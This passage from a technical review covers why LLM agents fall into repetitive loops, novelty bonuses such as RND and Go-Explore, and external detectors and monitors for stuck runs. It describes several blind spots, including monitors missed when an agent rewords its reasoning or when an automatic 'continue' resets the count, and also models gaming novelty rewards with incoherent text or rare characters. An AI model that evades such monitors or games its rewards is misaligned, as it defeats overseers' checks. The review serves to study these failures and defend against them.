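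A summary changes much more than whether the agent can see a given call. To isolate the effect of seeing the call, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, each ending just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each history, with and without the most recent completed call and its result, and had the model choose its next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it did not.

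The form of the record hardly mattered. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line note of the action and its result, and 43.3% with no record. The versions were the same length, so a shorter history cannot explain the difference.

This seems to contradict Gumaan, who found that a record *encourages* repetition. The experiments differ in model size and in the calls they used. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B made the calls 73.7% of the time when it had never made them before, so a record of earlier calls could lower the rate a great deal. Gumaan's broken calls started with a low probability, and the presence of their wording in the record could raise it. A record may well have both effects, with the balance depending on how likely the action was without it.

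Deleting history can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. Wan and colleagues raised scores in most of their environments by cutting history. When Chen and colleagues tried a milder cut in CodeGym, keeping 6 of every 12 rounds, loops rose from 29.0% to 37.0% and success fell from 31.7% to 28.3%. Cutting is probably safer when the latest observation contains most of what the agent needs, as in some games, than when the agent has to remember earlier results.

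### Why loops persist when the record is there

Qwen3-8B loops even with its full history partly because small risks add up. If each step had an independent 3.3% chance of being a repeat, a run of 12 steps, about the average length here, would have a 33% chance of containing at least one repeat. The actual risk was higher later in a run. With the full history, 2.3% of the first five steps were repeats, compared with 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

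The record of a call also seems to lose influence as the run goes on. Chen and colleagues took points where the agent had looped and cut the history off right after the repeated call's first execution. The model then repeated the call immediately in 4.9% of samples, compared with 16.5% when the history included all the later steps. The longer history still contained the record word for word, but the agent had much more text to take into account.

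Knowing that it has already made a call isn't enough for the agent either, because some calls are worth repeating. One test used 80 points where trying a call again made sense because it had since returned something different. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 51.7% of samples there, compared with 16.5% at the looping points, so it could partly tell a useful check from a pointless one. When it misjudges whether the result will change, it loops even though the evidence is in its context.

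Better summaries only partly prevent loops. Chen and colleagues tried several that listed past actions, and the agent still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. With ordinary summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context in full, which is close to the loop rate without compression. In another 32.1%, summaries had replaced every call that the agent repeated. Compression thus appears to add a new source of loops to an existing one, which is why the researchers went on to train the model itself.

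### Training

Reinforcement learning can make an agent's behaviour narrower. Training makes the actions from higher-reward runs more likely, and the updated policy then generates the next runs. A habit that earns reward early therefore appears increasingly often, and an approach the agent has stopped trying can't earn any reward. Chen and colleagues report that a 2025 paper on a training system called RAGEN showed that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

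*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a form of repetition called template collapse, in which an agent writes nearly identical reasoning for different inputs. The paper distinguishes how much the reasoning varies for the same input, measured by the conditional entropy H(Z | X), from how much it depends on the input, measured by the mutual information I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X). Here X is the agent's full input and Z is the reasoning it writes.

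An agent's reasoning can have high conditional entropy given its input but almost no mutual information with that input. For example, the agent might phrase its reasoning in many ways but choose among the same phrases whatever the tool has just returned. Checking only the entropy would miss this problem. A common safeguard in training is a bonus for varied output, but the bonus applies equally to every input, so it can increase variety without making the agent respond to what it sees. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the last observation, a failed action won't change the plan, and the agent may well repeat the action.

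The training reward can also fail to discourage repetition. If it depends only on the final outcome, a run that succeeds after ten pointless calls earns as much as one that succeeds without any. When Wang and colleagues trained models with such a reward, the average share of the history taken up by failed actions and error messages rose in all six combinations of model and environment.

In ALFWorld, training raised the share of Qwen3-8B's text taken up by failures from 6.7% to 8.7%, even though the proportion of runs with any error fell from 27.0% to 18.3%. Within the runs with errors, failures rose from about 25% of the text to about 48%. Long streaks of failed actions would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues counted errors, not repeats. The trained model completed 21.0% of its runs with errors, compared with 8.2% before training, so training did not simply make it worse at recovering.

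Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase repetition. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of greedy responses, and a version with a little extra reinforcement learning looped in 45%. The Qwen3 models that resisted self-conditioning had also gone through reinforcement learning. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards and how long it lasts.

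### Manipulation and correlation

The evidence is best for lost records, because Chen and colleagues removed a single record and measured repetition directly. Gumaan's test of copying is just as direct but covers only very small models. Researchers have also varied temperature in both reasoning models and agents, and found fewer loops at higher temperatures. The learning-error explanation has been tested under controlled conditions only in the graph tasks. For real models, the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing student models with their teachers and easy problems with hard ones.

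The experiments on self-conditioning and failed turns changed the history, but they measured accuracy and success, so they are only indirect evidence about repetition. The attention patterns and the fall in entropy before a loop are correlations. Comparisons before and after reinforcement learning show that failures can take up more of the history afterward, but they don't establish that narrower reasoning makes an agent repeat its actions.

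## Why do reinforcement-learning agents stall, and do novelty bonuses help?

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has earned reward, so the agent cannot learn until it finds some. If rewards are too rare, or a small one is much easier to reach than a large one, training can stall, meaning the policy stops improving from one run to the next. The usual remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely or never seen. Novelty bonuses have helped with some very hard exploration problems, and researchers now also use them to train language models. How well they work depends a lot on what counts as new.

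### Rewards that are too rare or too close

Suppose an agent has four possible actions and earns a reward only for one exact sequence of ten. If it picks actions at random, its chance of success is (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For a sequence of twenty, it is about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Until the first success, every run earns zero, so the rewards provide no basis for favoring one run over another. Most real tasks allow more than one route, which improves the odds, but they still fall exponentially as the number of actions needed to reach the reward grows.

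The classic test case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and dodges enemies. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Robots face the same problem. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found no rewards in a billion frames.

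Adding rewards that are easier to earn can trap an agent in a local optimum, where any small change in behaviour lowers its reward although a larger change would raise it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to a coffee machine. The robot may get stuck in a dead end near the machine because every step back out lowers its reward. Montezuma's Revenge also has a local optimum. Its first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two doors. To reach it, the player has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately.

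Language models have an advantage because their first attempts are far from random, but they can still stall. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 2,048 attempts at each of a set of hard coding problems, and it solved 69% of them at least once. The best existing training method they tried raised its single-attempt success rate to 64%. None of the existing methods they tried got past 69%, because the model had no successes on the remaining problems to learn from.

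### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

r′ = r + β / √n(s)

Here r is the task reward, n(s) is the number of visits to state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β at a count of 1, β/2 at 4, and β/10 at 100. The formula uses a square root because the error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable.

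A bonus like this can break a long gap between rewards into short ones. In the ten-step example, suppose each correct action moves the agent one room along an eleven-room corridor and each wrong action sends it back to the start. The agent gets a large bonus each time it reaches a new room, so it can learn the sequence one step at a time. But if every wrong action also led somewhere new, there would be more than a million places to visit, and the bonus would do little to narrow the search.

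Counting visits also fails when no two states are exactly alike, as with camera images. Pseudo-counts, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, get around this with a model that predicts how likely each observation is. If seeing an observation once more barely changes its predicted probability, the agent has probably seen many like it, and the observation gets a high pseudo-count. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent with a novelty bonus based on pseudo-counts explored 15 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

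A designer also has to decide how much of the agent's history a novelty bonus should cover. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever seen, from episodic bonuses, which reset with each run. An episodic bonus is closer to what a stuck agent needs because it reflects what the agent has already tried in the current run.

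### Curiosity and Random Network Distillation

Another approach, often called curiosity, measures novelty by prediction error. A network predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the agent's bonus is the size of the network's error. The network gets better at predicting situations it has seen often, so the bonus for those situations shrinks.

Burda and colleagues replaced the prediction problem with an artificial one. Their method, Random Network Distillation (RND), has four steps:

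1. Create a "target" network with random weights and never change it. It turns any observation x into a list of numbers f(x).
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same numbers from the observations that the agent collects.
3. Use the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², as the bonus.
4. Rescale the bonus to a consistent size and add it to the game's own reward.

The predictor makes larger errors on new screens than on familiar ones because it has had less training on them. This is true even though the target's output has no useful meaning.

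RND was a big step forward in 2018. After about two billion frames of training, it averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even when Burda and colleagues removed the game's reward, the agents consistently found more than half the rooms.

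The bonus didn't help in every game. With RND, the agent never found a positive reward in another game, Pitfall, and did about as well as the plain algorithm in Solaris. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans. Their agent rarely found the strategy of saving keys for the last two doors.

Some of the progress probably came from things other than the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) attached several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and tuned each on Montezuma's Revenge. Pseudo-counts, an older bonus, matched the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The comparison left out other techniques from the RND paper that had been critical to its final score.

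### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus can trap an agent in front of anything random. In one thought experiment, an agent finds a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next frame, so its bonus never fades and it keeps watching forever.

Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. They made the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway then couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through. The agent with a prediction-error bonus, which was meant to help it get unstuck, ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged only 400 points. RND avoids this trap because the target's output depends only on the current observation, so the predictor never has to predict a random outcome.

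Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that other bonuses have a similar problem. They imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice about whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the display's probabilities, so watching it reveals nothing about the machine.

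A count-based bonus still favours the display. With the display off, nearly every observation is the same and the bonus shrinks. With it on, the observations are spread over four labels, so the total bonus over a long run is nearly twice as large. For any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. Viteri and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards based on surprise. These proofs are about the best possible policy under each reward, which training may never find, but they show that the problem is in the reward itself.

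Rewarding the agent for what it learns about its environment avoids the trap. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in environments with a finite number of possibilities, a strictly better explorer always gains more total information. But Burda and colleagues found that methods that reward improvements in prediction tend to require a lot of computation, so they looked for a simpler method.

### Distraction from the task

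A novelty bonus can reward an agent for exploring things that have nothing to do with its task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if the bonus doesn't fade, the agent may keep exploring parts of the environment it already understands, and its final policy may be worse at the task. A designer can shrink the bonus over time, but shrinking it too early removes the incentive to explore before the agent has found the reward.

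*Venture* (2026), which trains robot policies, instead keeps the bonus small from the start. It weights the bonus so that the average novelty return is a tenth of the reward for one success. Without such a limit, a robot might drop an object or leave its workspace just because that is new. In a test on recorded data, the novelty return fell to 4–5% of the reward for one success over the next four rounds. With these rewards, a robot would earn less by giving up a reliable success for novelty, but even a small bonus can still guide a robot that has never succeeded, since it has no success to give up.

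### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that earlier exploration methods had two deeper faults. One is detachment, where an agent loses track of a promising area. Suppose it explores part of one corridor, using up the bonus there, and then spends a long time in another. The rest of the first corridor is still worth exploring, but the agent gets little bonus on the way to it and may have forgotten the route.

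The other fault is derailment, in which random actions meant for exploration stop an agent from getting back to a promising place. Most agents take random actions throughout, including on the way back. If the return takes 100 exact steps and 5% of actions are random, only 0.6% of attempts avoid a random action. Lowering the share of random actions makes the return easier, but the agent then explores little once it arrives.

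Go-Explore separates the two activities. It keeps an archive of states the agent has reached and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring, either by loading a saved state of the simulator or by using a policy trained to reach chosen states.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Group similar states into "cells", and add any new cell to the archive along with the route to it. If the cell is already there, keep whichever route is better.

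The routes are fixed sequences of actions, so they can fail as soon as something unexpected happens. A second phase therefore uses the routes as demonstrations to train a policy, with random disturbances added to the game.

| Method | Mean score, Montezuma's Revenge | Mean score, Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with a prediction-error bonus | 400 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | −3 |
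| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge when its cells used game-specific information such as the room number and the agent's position. The comparison with RND isn't entirely fair, because Go-Explore could load saved states while it explored and RND had to play from the beginning.

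The robot-arm experiment is better evidence that returning matters. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a second agent with a count-based bonus and the same cells as Go-Explore. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore, it had found no rewards. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and its final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Both agents had the same definition of novelty, so a better bonus can't explain the difference. Loading saved states probably explains much of it, because it lets the agent explore further without first learning a reliable grasp.

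Go-Explore still depends on a good definition of a cell. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) points out that the Atari version groups screens by shrinking them and removing colour, so two different situations can end up in the same cell, and the archive loses one of them. This may be why only 57 of 100 runs reached the second level of Montezuma's Revenge. In much of the real world, an agent also cannot load a saved state, for example to return to the moment before it sent an email.

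### New text

A language model can almost always write something it has never written before, so a bonus for new text is easy to earn. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its score on some novelty measures by producing incoherent text. Researchers have tried rewarding new text, new answers and new states of the environment, with quite different effects.

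In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reward a model for unfamiliar stretches of reasoning, estimating how often it has visited a state without keeping a list. Each time the model passes through a state, they label the state with a fresh set of coin flips, each +1 or −1, and train a network to predict the label. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is their average over all visits. After n visits, that average has an expected square of 1/n, so squaring the network's output gives an estimate of 1/n. The network treats similar text similarly, so the estimate also works for passages that are not exact repeats.

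Zhang and colleagues added this bonus to GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. Across six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 42.2%. With DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, it rose from 42.2% to 44.9%. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60% with GRPO, a difference of only three problems. They also had to filter the bonus, because the model could otherwise earn it through pointless repetition, irrelevant code or rare characters.

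Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty in the model's internal activations. They average the activations over a response to get a vector h and calculate:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over earlier responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that was rare among earlier responses. It generalises a count, because if responses fell into completely separate categories, the bonus would equal 1/(λ + n), where n is the number of earlier responses in the same category. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as one trained with plain GRPO did in 256.

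Other methods limit the damage that a bad bonus can do. *CDE* (2025) rewards text to which the model assigns low probability but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *ExTra* (2026) gives a bonus only to correct answers, which avoids rewarding new kinds of failure but doesn't help on problems the model has never solved. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses the bonus to train a separate network that explores, and trains the final model only on a filtered selection of that network's attempts.

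### New answers

Many different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, so it can make more sense to count answers than chains of reasoning. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that even after many attempts, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics question on average. The researchers gave each answer a bonus of √(1/N), where N is the number of times the model had already given that answer to the question.

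The novelty bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it made the models revisit wrong answers too often. A wrong answer to a mathematics question stays wrong, so there is no reason to try it again, whereas a slot machine that lost once may still be a good bet. They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, for example, an answer earned a bonus if the model had given it fewer than four times and a penalty if it had given it more than four times. This version improved results on both training and test questions.

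The same study helps explain why training narrows a model's behaviour, an effect *RAGEN-2* also found in agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on questions the model had not yet solved. Those questions had produced no reward, so the model must have carried over narrower habits from questions it could solve. However, the models in all these experiments gave single answers and didn't have to deal with a changing environment.

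### New states

An agent can produce new text without doing anything new in its environment. Szot and colleagues observe that a phone-operating agent can tap the same button at slightly different positions, and a coding agent can change a program's syntax without changing what it does. When they trained a coding agent with an RND bonus for novel output, it did worse than one trained with plain GRPO. They tested this in only one environment, but their explanation would apply in many others. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly argues that a curious agent should try to predict how its environment will respond, which measures of the model's own output cannot capture.

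Szot and colleagues instead had the agent write a short strategy before each action. They sampled the strategy at a high temperature, to get varied plans, and the action at a lower one, to carry out the plan accurately. During training, they also showed the agent strategies that had failed and asked for different ones. The method had a higher success rate on unseen tasks than GRPO in all four environments, including 29.2% versus 22.0% in coding and 36.7% versus 21.9% in operating a phone. On the coding problems used in training, the agent reached 73%, above the 69% that the original model could solve in 2,048 attempts. The method varies the agent's strategies without a novelty bonus, and different strategies are more likely to lead to different outcomes.

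*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discourages loops by penalising any step whose observation has already appeared in the run, instead of rewarding new observations. Each penalty is a fortieth of the reward for success. The total is proportional to the number of repeats, so in a run of fixed length the agent minimises the penalty by seeing as many different observations as possible. Unlike a positive bonus, the penalty never rewards extra wandering, because its best possible value is zero.

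Dupty and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on ALFWorld's household tasks, one with the penalty and one without. In unseen rooms, the penalty cut the share of steps with repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6%. The agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of runs with the penalty, compared with 64.8% without it. After longer training, the penalised agent completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks.

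The penalty also affects actions the agent has never tried. In ALFWorld, failed actions typically return the same message, so the second failure in a run counts as a repeat even if the action was different. This teaches the agent to check whether an action is possible, which is useful there. In other environments, the same rule could discourage sensible experiments or punish an agent for waiting while a program finishes. ALFWorld is also an easy test, as a simple script can solve all the unseen games in Chen and Chen's study. In the shopping benchmark WebShop, the penalised agent's success rate was 78.3%, compared with 65.0% for an earlier method, but its repetition rate was only slightly lower, at 40.8% against 43.3%. Most of the gain in success probably came from something other than fewer repeats.

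*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty in web apps as running a piece of the app's code for the first time. An agent can't fake this by rewording its output, and it can't keep earning the reward by circling between pages because each piece of code counts only once. The researchers collected runs in 86 apps and trained an agent on the steps leading up to new code. In ten unseen apps, an average of 20.7 of its 50 actions triggered new code, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two other small agents and 20.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model. These counts measure how widely an agent explores and don't show whether it can finish a task.

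A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents? (2026)* gave document-search agents a bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other run in the batch had retrieved. The bonus brought no extra gain, although the two training runs being compared used different amounts of computing power. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so there was little variety left to add.

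### Novelty and danger

An agent that avoids dangerous states seldom visits them, so they keep a high novelty bonus. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges.

One of their design choices may have encouraged this. They calculated the novelty return as if the game continued after the agent died, because an agent that loses all future novelty bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. Agents trained this way explored more rooms. In a video game, an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place, but a robot that falls down the stairs or an agent that deletes a customer's files does lasting damage.

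Keeping the novelty bonus small, as in *Venture*, protects the agent's successes but may not protect anything else. If the task reward includes no penalty for breaking a vase, even a tiny bonus can lead the agent to break it. Safe-exploration methods therefore try to identify actions the agent cannot undo and discourage them separately.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility from experience. After an agent takes action a in state s, the method waits up to K steps to see whether the agent gets back to s. It records y = 1 if so and y = 0 if not, and updates a running average:

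Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Φ(s, a) + αy

An action with Φ near 1 is usually reversible, but the estimate can be wrong in both directions. An agent may fail to return because it had no reason to, and it may return to an identical-looking screen after sending an email it can't take back.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses human labels instead. When an agent gets into a state it can't recover from, it asks a person to reset the environment and mark the first irreversible state. Every later state is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by binary search, which takes about ten checks for a run of 1,000 steps. Training then gives each step in an irreversible state a reward of R_min − ε, slightly less than the lowest ordinary reward. With a discount factor γ, entering such a state is worth (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ) in total. This is less than R_min/(1 − γ), the lowest possible total in the reversible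 states, so the agent learns to prefer any reversible alternative.

Both methods learn from irreversible actions that have already happened. A more cautious designer could start with Φ near 0, so that the agent treats every unfamiliar action as irreversible until experience suggests otherwise. But then the novelty bonus is largest for the actions that the safety estimate rates as most dangerous. How much exploration the designer gives up should depend on whether the agent is in a simulator or in a setting where its mistakes can cause real harm.

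### What a training bonus can do for a stuck agent

A novelty bonus normally applies only during training. After training, a stuck agent gets no extra reward for trying something new, so the bonus helps only if it has left the agent with better habits. Dupty and colleagues' penalty seems to have improved the agent's habits. In unseen rooms, the agent followed an impossible action with a possible one 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% without the penalty.

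Better exploration doesn't guarantee progress, though. When the penalised agent failed, it tended to keep finding new observations until it ran out of steps, whereas the comparison agent's failures were mostly repetition. Training may therefore have replaced loops with stagnation on those tasks.

The benefit also depends on the agent's record of what it has tried. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the two small agents that discarded parts of their history soon stopped finding new code, while the agents that kept all of it, in full or in compressed form, continued to progress. The agents used different models, so memory may not be the only reason. Even Tian and colleagues' own agent got stuck in the shopping app Pinduoduo, where it kept trying to click buttons behind a pop-up window.

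A bonus also cannot make up for missing ability. In Szot and colleagues' tests, a 600-million-parameter model barely benefited from their exploration method because it could not come up with useful strategies or follow them.

Novelty can be used without any training. Tuyls and colleagues had a model write many responses to a question, used their formula to pick the ones that differed most, and sent only those to a checker. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this improved efficiency by more than 50% on four of their benchmarks, measured by how many responses they had to check before finding a correct one. The method reduces checking but not the computation needed to write the responses. It is harder to apply to a stuck agent because checking a possible action usually means carrying it out, which is safe only if the agent can undo it or try it first in a copy of the environment.

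## How can a stuck agent be detected from outside?

The harness records everything an agent does, so a separate program can read that record and flag the run as stuck. This detector can miss a stuck run or flag a healthy one. The detectors that use the least compute only count steps, while those that use the most have a second language model read the run. Using more compute doesn't guarantee better accuracy, and several recent systems combine a rule that needs little compute with a check that needs more.

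### Step and budget limits

The simplest detector stops any run that exceeds a fixed number of steps, tokens or dollars. Fan and colleagues, for example, allow at most 300 steps. A limit caps what a run can use even if every other detector fails. But an agent that gets stuck at step 10 can still waste 290 steps, and the limit also ends slow runs that would have succeeded.

Choosing one limit for all tasks is hard. In their paper on *TokenEconomizer*, a system for reducing the cost of coding agents, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks from six software projects. On tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20. On tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, the averages were 36 and 31, so a limit low enough to stop most failures there would probably stop many successes too.

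Li and colleagues therefore calculate a separate turn budget for each project:

B = 1.25 × Q₉₀

Q₉₀ is the 90th percentile of turn counts among earlier successful runs in that project. If 90% of them took 32 turns or fewer, for example, the budget is 40. A run that exceeds its budget gets a closer look but doesn't stop automatically.

### Repeated calls

A detector can also look for identical tool calls. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, flags an agent that makes the same call, such as reading the same file, three times in a row. Fan and colleagues' harness reminds the agent to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical calls that all fail.

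Rules that count streaks miss any loop with more than one step, such as an alternation between A and B. The open-source assistant zeptoclaw instead checks whether any action occurs three times in the last eight, which catches the alternation at its fifth step. This rule still misses a cycle of four different actions, because three occurrences of the same action span nine steps.

A longer window catches longer cycles but also flags more legitimate work. A coding agent should rerun the same tests after each edit, and an agent reading a long list may have to click "next page" twenty times. Developers can handle some of these cases with exceptions. OpenRouter, a service for accessing many models, lets them turn off blocking for a tool they know repeats harmlessly. openskynet has separate detectors for general repetition, status checks that show no change, and alternation, so a developer can disable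 just the one that causes false alarms.

### Calls and their results

Comparing results as well as calls removes many of these false alarms. Page 2 of a list differs from page 1, so clicking "next page" no longer counts as repetition. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default and looks for five patterns:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | 4 times |
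| The same action produces an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without any user input | 3 messages in a row |
| Two different action-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The history repeatedly exceeds the context window | No number in the documentation |

The thresholds allow a couple of retries, which makes sense because a network error may go away by itself. A rule like the first would have caught the repeated database query in the Funnel trial the fourth time it ran.

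The OpenHands detector could miss some loops. It compares the "thought" that accompanies an action as well as the action itself, so an agent that rewords its reasoning each time could repeat the same call without producing a match. It also considers only what happened after the last user message. This makes sense when a person has just given new instructions, but a program that automatically sends "continue" as the user would keep resetting the count. The agent that kept inspecting, opening and closing a microwave was in a three-step cycle, which appears to fit none of the five patterns.

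Chen and colleagues' definition would detect the microwave loop at its first repeat, but using it to trigger intervention would also flag many agents that aren't stuck.

### Similar text

To catch steps that differ by only a few words, a detector can convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

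cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested this on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant. They had labelled 57 runs as containing a "bad cycle", such as fetching information the agent already had. When they flagged every run in which two related steps had a similarity above 0.85, they caught 52 of the 57 but also flagged 267 healthy runs.

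Most of the false alarms came from tables of daily share prices. Tables for two companies have similar embeddings even when the prices are quite different, so an agent that was correctly comparing companies seemed to be repeating itself. A similar problem could affect any agent that works through many forms, log files or search results with the same layout.

### Progress that has stopped

None of these rules catches an agent that keeps trying different things that don't work. For that, the detector needs a progress signal, such as passed tests. If gₜ is the signal at step t, a simple rule flags the run when its best value has not improved for N steps:

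max(g₁, …, gₜ) = max(g₁, …, gₜ₋ₙ), with n = N

This rule doesn't depend on how varied the actions are, but it can flag an agent that is still preparing. A coding agent may read files for 25 steps before its first edit, and no new test can pass until then. With N = 20, the detector would flag the agent shortly before that edit. A larger N avoids this but lets stuck agents waste more steps.

Many tasks have no measure of progress as clear as passed tests, so some detectors only check whether anything has changed. With its example settings, AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* warns an agent after 8 steps and aborts after 15, and one trigger is an unchanged screen. This trigger catches clicks that do nothing, but it misses an agent that keeps switching Bluetooth on and off or scrolls endlessly for a video that can't exist, because the screen keeps changing.

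The signal should also come from outside the agent. In Park and Choi's deployment, a detector that relied on the agent's own check would have raised no alert.

The following table compares the rules on four common situations, assuming that each looks back over a window of recent steps.

| What the agent does | Same call | Same call and result | Similar text | No progress for N steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
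| Waits for a long job, checking its status | False alarm | False alarm if the status stays the same | False alarm | False alarm if the wait exceeds N |
| Reads a long list page by page | False alarm | No alarm | Possible false alarm | Depends on the signal |
| Reruns tests after useful edits | False alarm | No alarm if results change | Possible false alarm | No alarm if more tests pass |
| Tries varied but useless approaches | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it |

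### Monitors trained on healthy runs

A rule finds only the patterns its designer anticipated. A statistical monitor instead learns what healthy runs look like and flags runs that depart from them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that takes under a millisecond per step and doesn't call a language model. It works as follows:

1. Convert each step into at least 43 numbers describing its text, the model's certainty about its tokens, and the action, including how long it took and whether it failed.
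2. Train a small network on healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers.
3. During a new run, measure how surprising each step is compared with the prediction, and accumulate the surprise over time.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold that about 95% of healthy runs stay below.

The running total is a standard statistical tool called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With κ = 0.5, ten steps in a row with a surprise of 1 raise the total from 0 to 5, although no single step stands out. When the surprise returns to zero, the total falls back toward 0 by 0.5 per step.

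The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* caught 71% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%, but only in a simulation for which Dubey generated the numbers directly, without running any agents. The paper's listed abstract attributes this result to 2,823 real runs, but according to the body, it comes from the simulation and is not the basis for any claim about real deployments.

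On the real runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of deliberately induced loops, depending on the dataset. When it was calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B and then applied to Llama-3.1-8B on matched tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its scores separated healthy runs from failures no better than chance. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs largely fixed this. A team would therefore need to collect new healthy runs whenever it changed the model, and probably also when it changed the tools.

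On recorded runs from another research group, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at the 5% budget, about the same as flagging runs at random. Much of the problem was that in 61% of these failures, the run ended within three steps of the first error, before the total could build up. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor caught about half. This is mildly encouraging for detecting stuck agents, since an agent in a loop usually keeps running for many steps.

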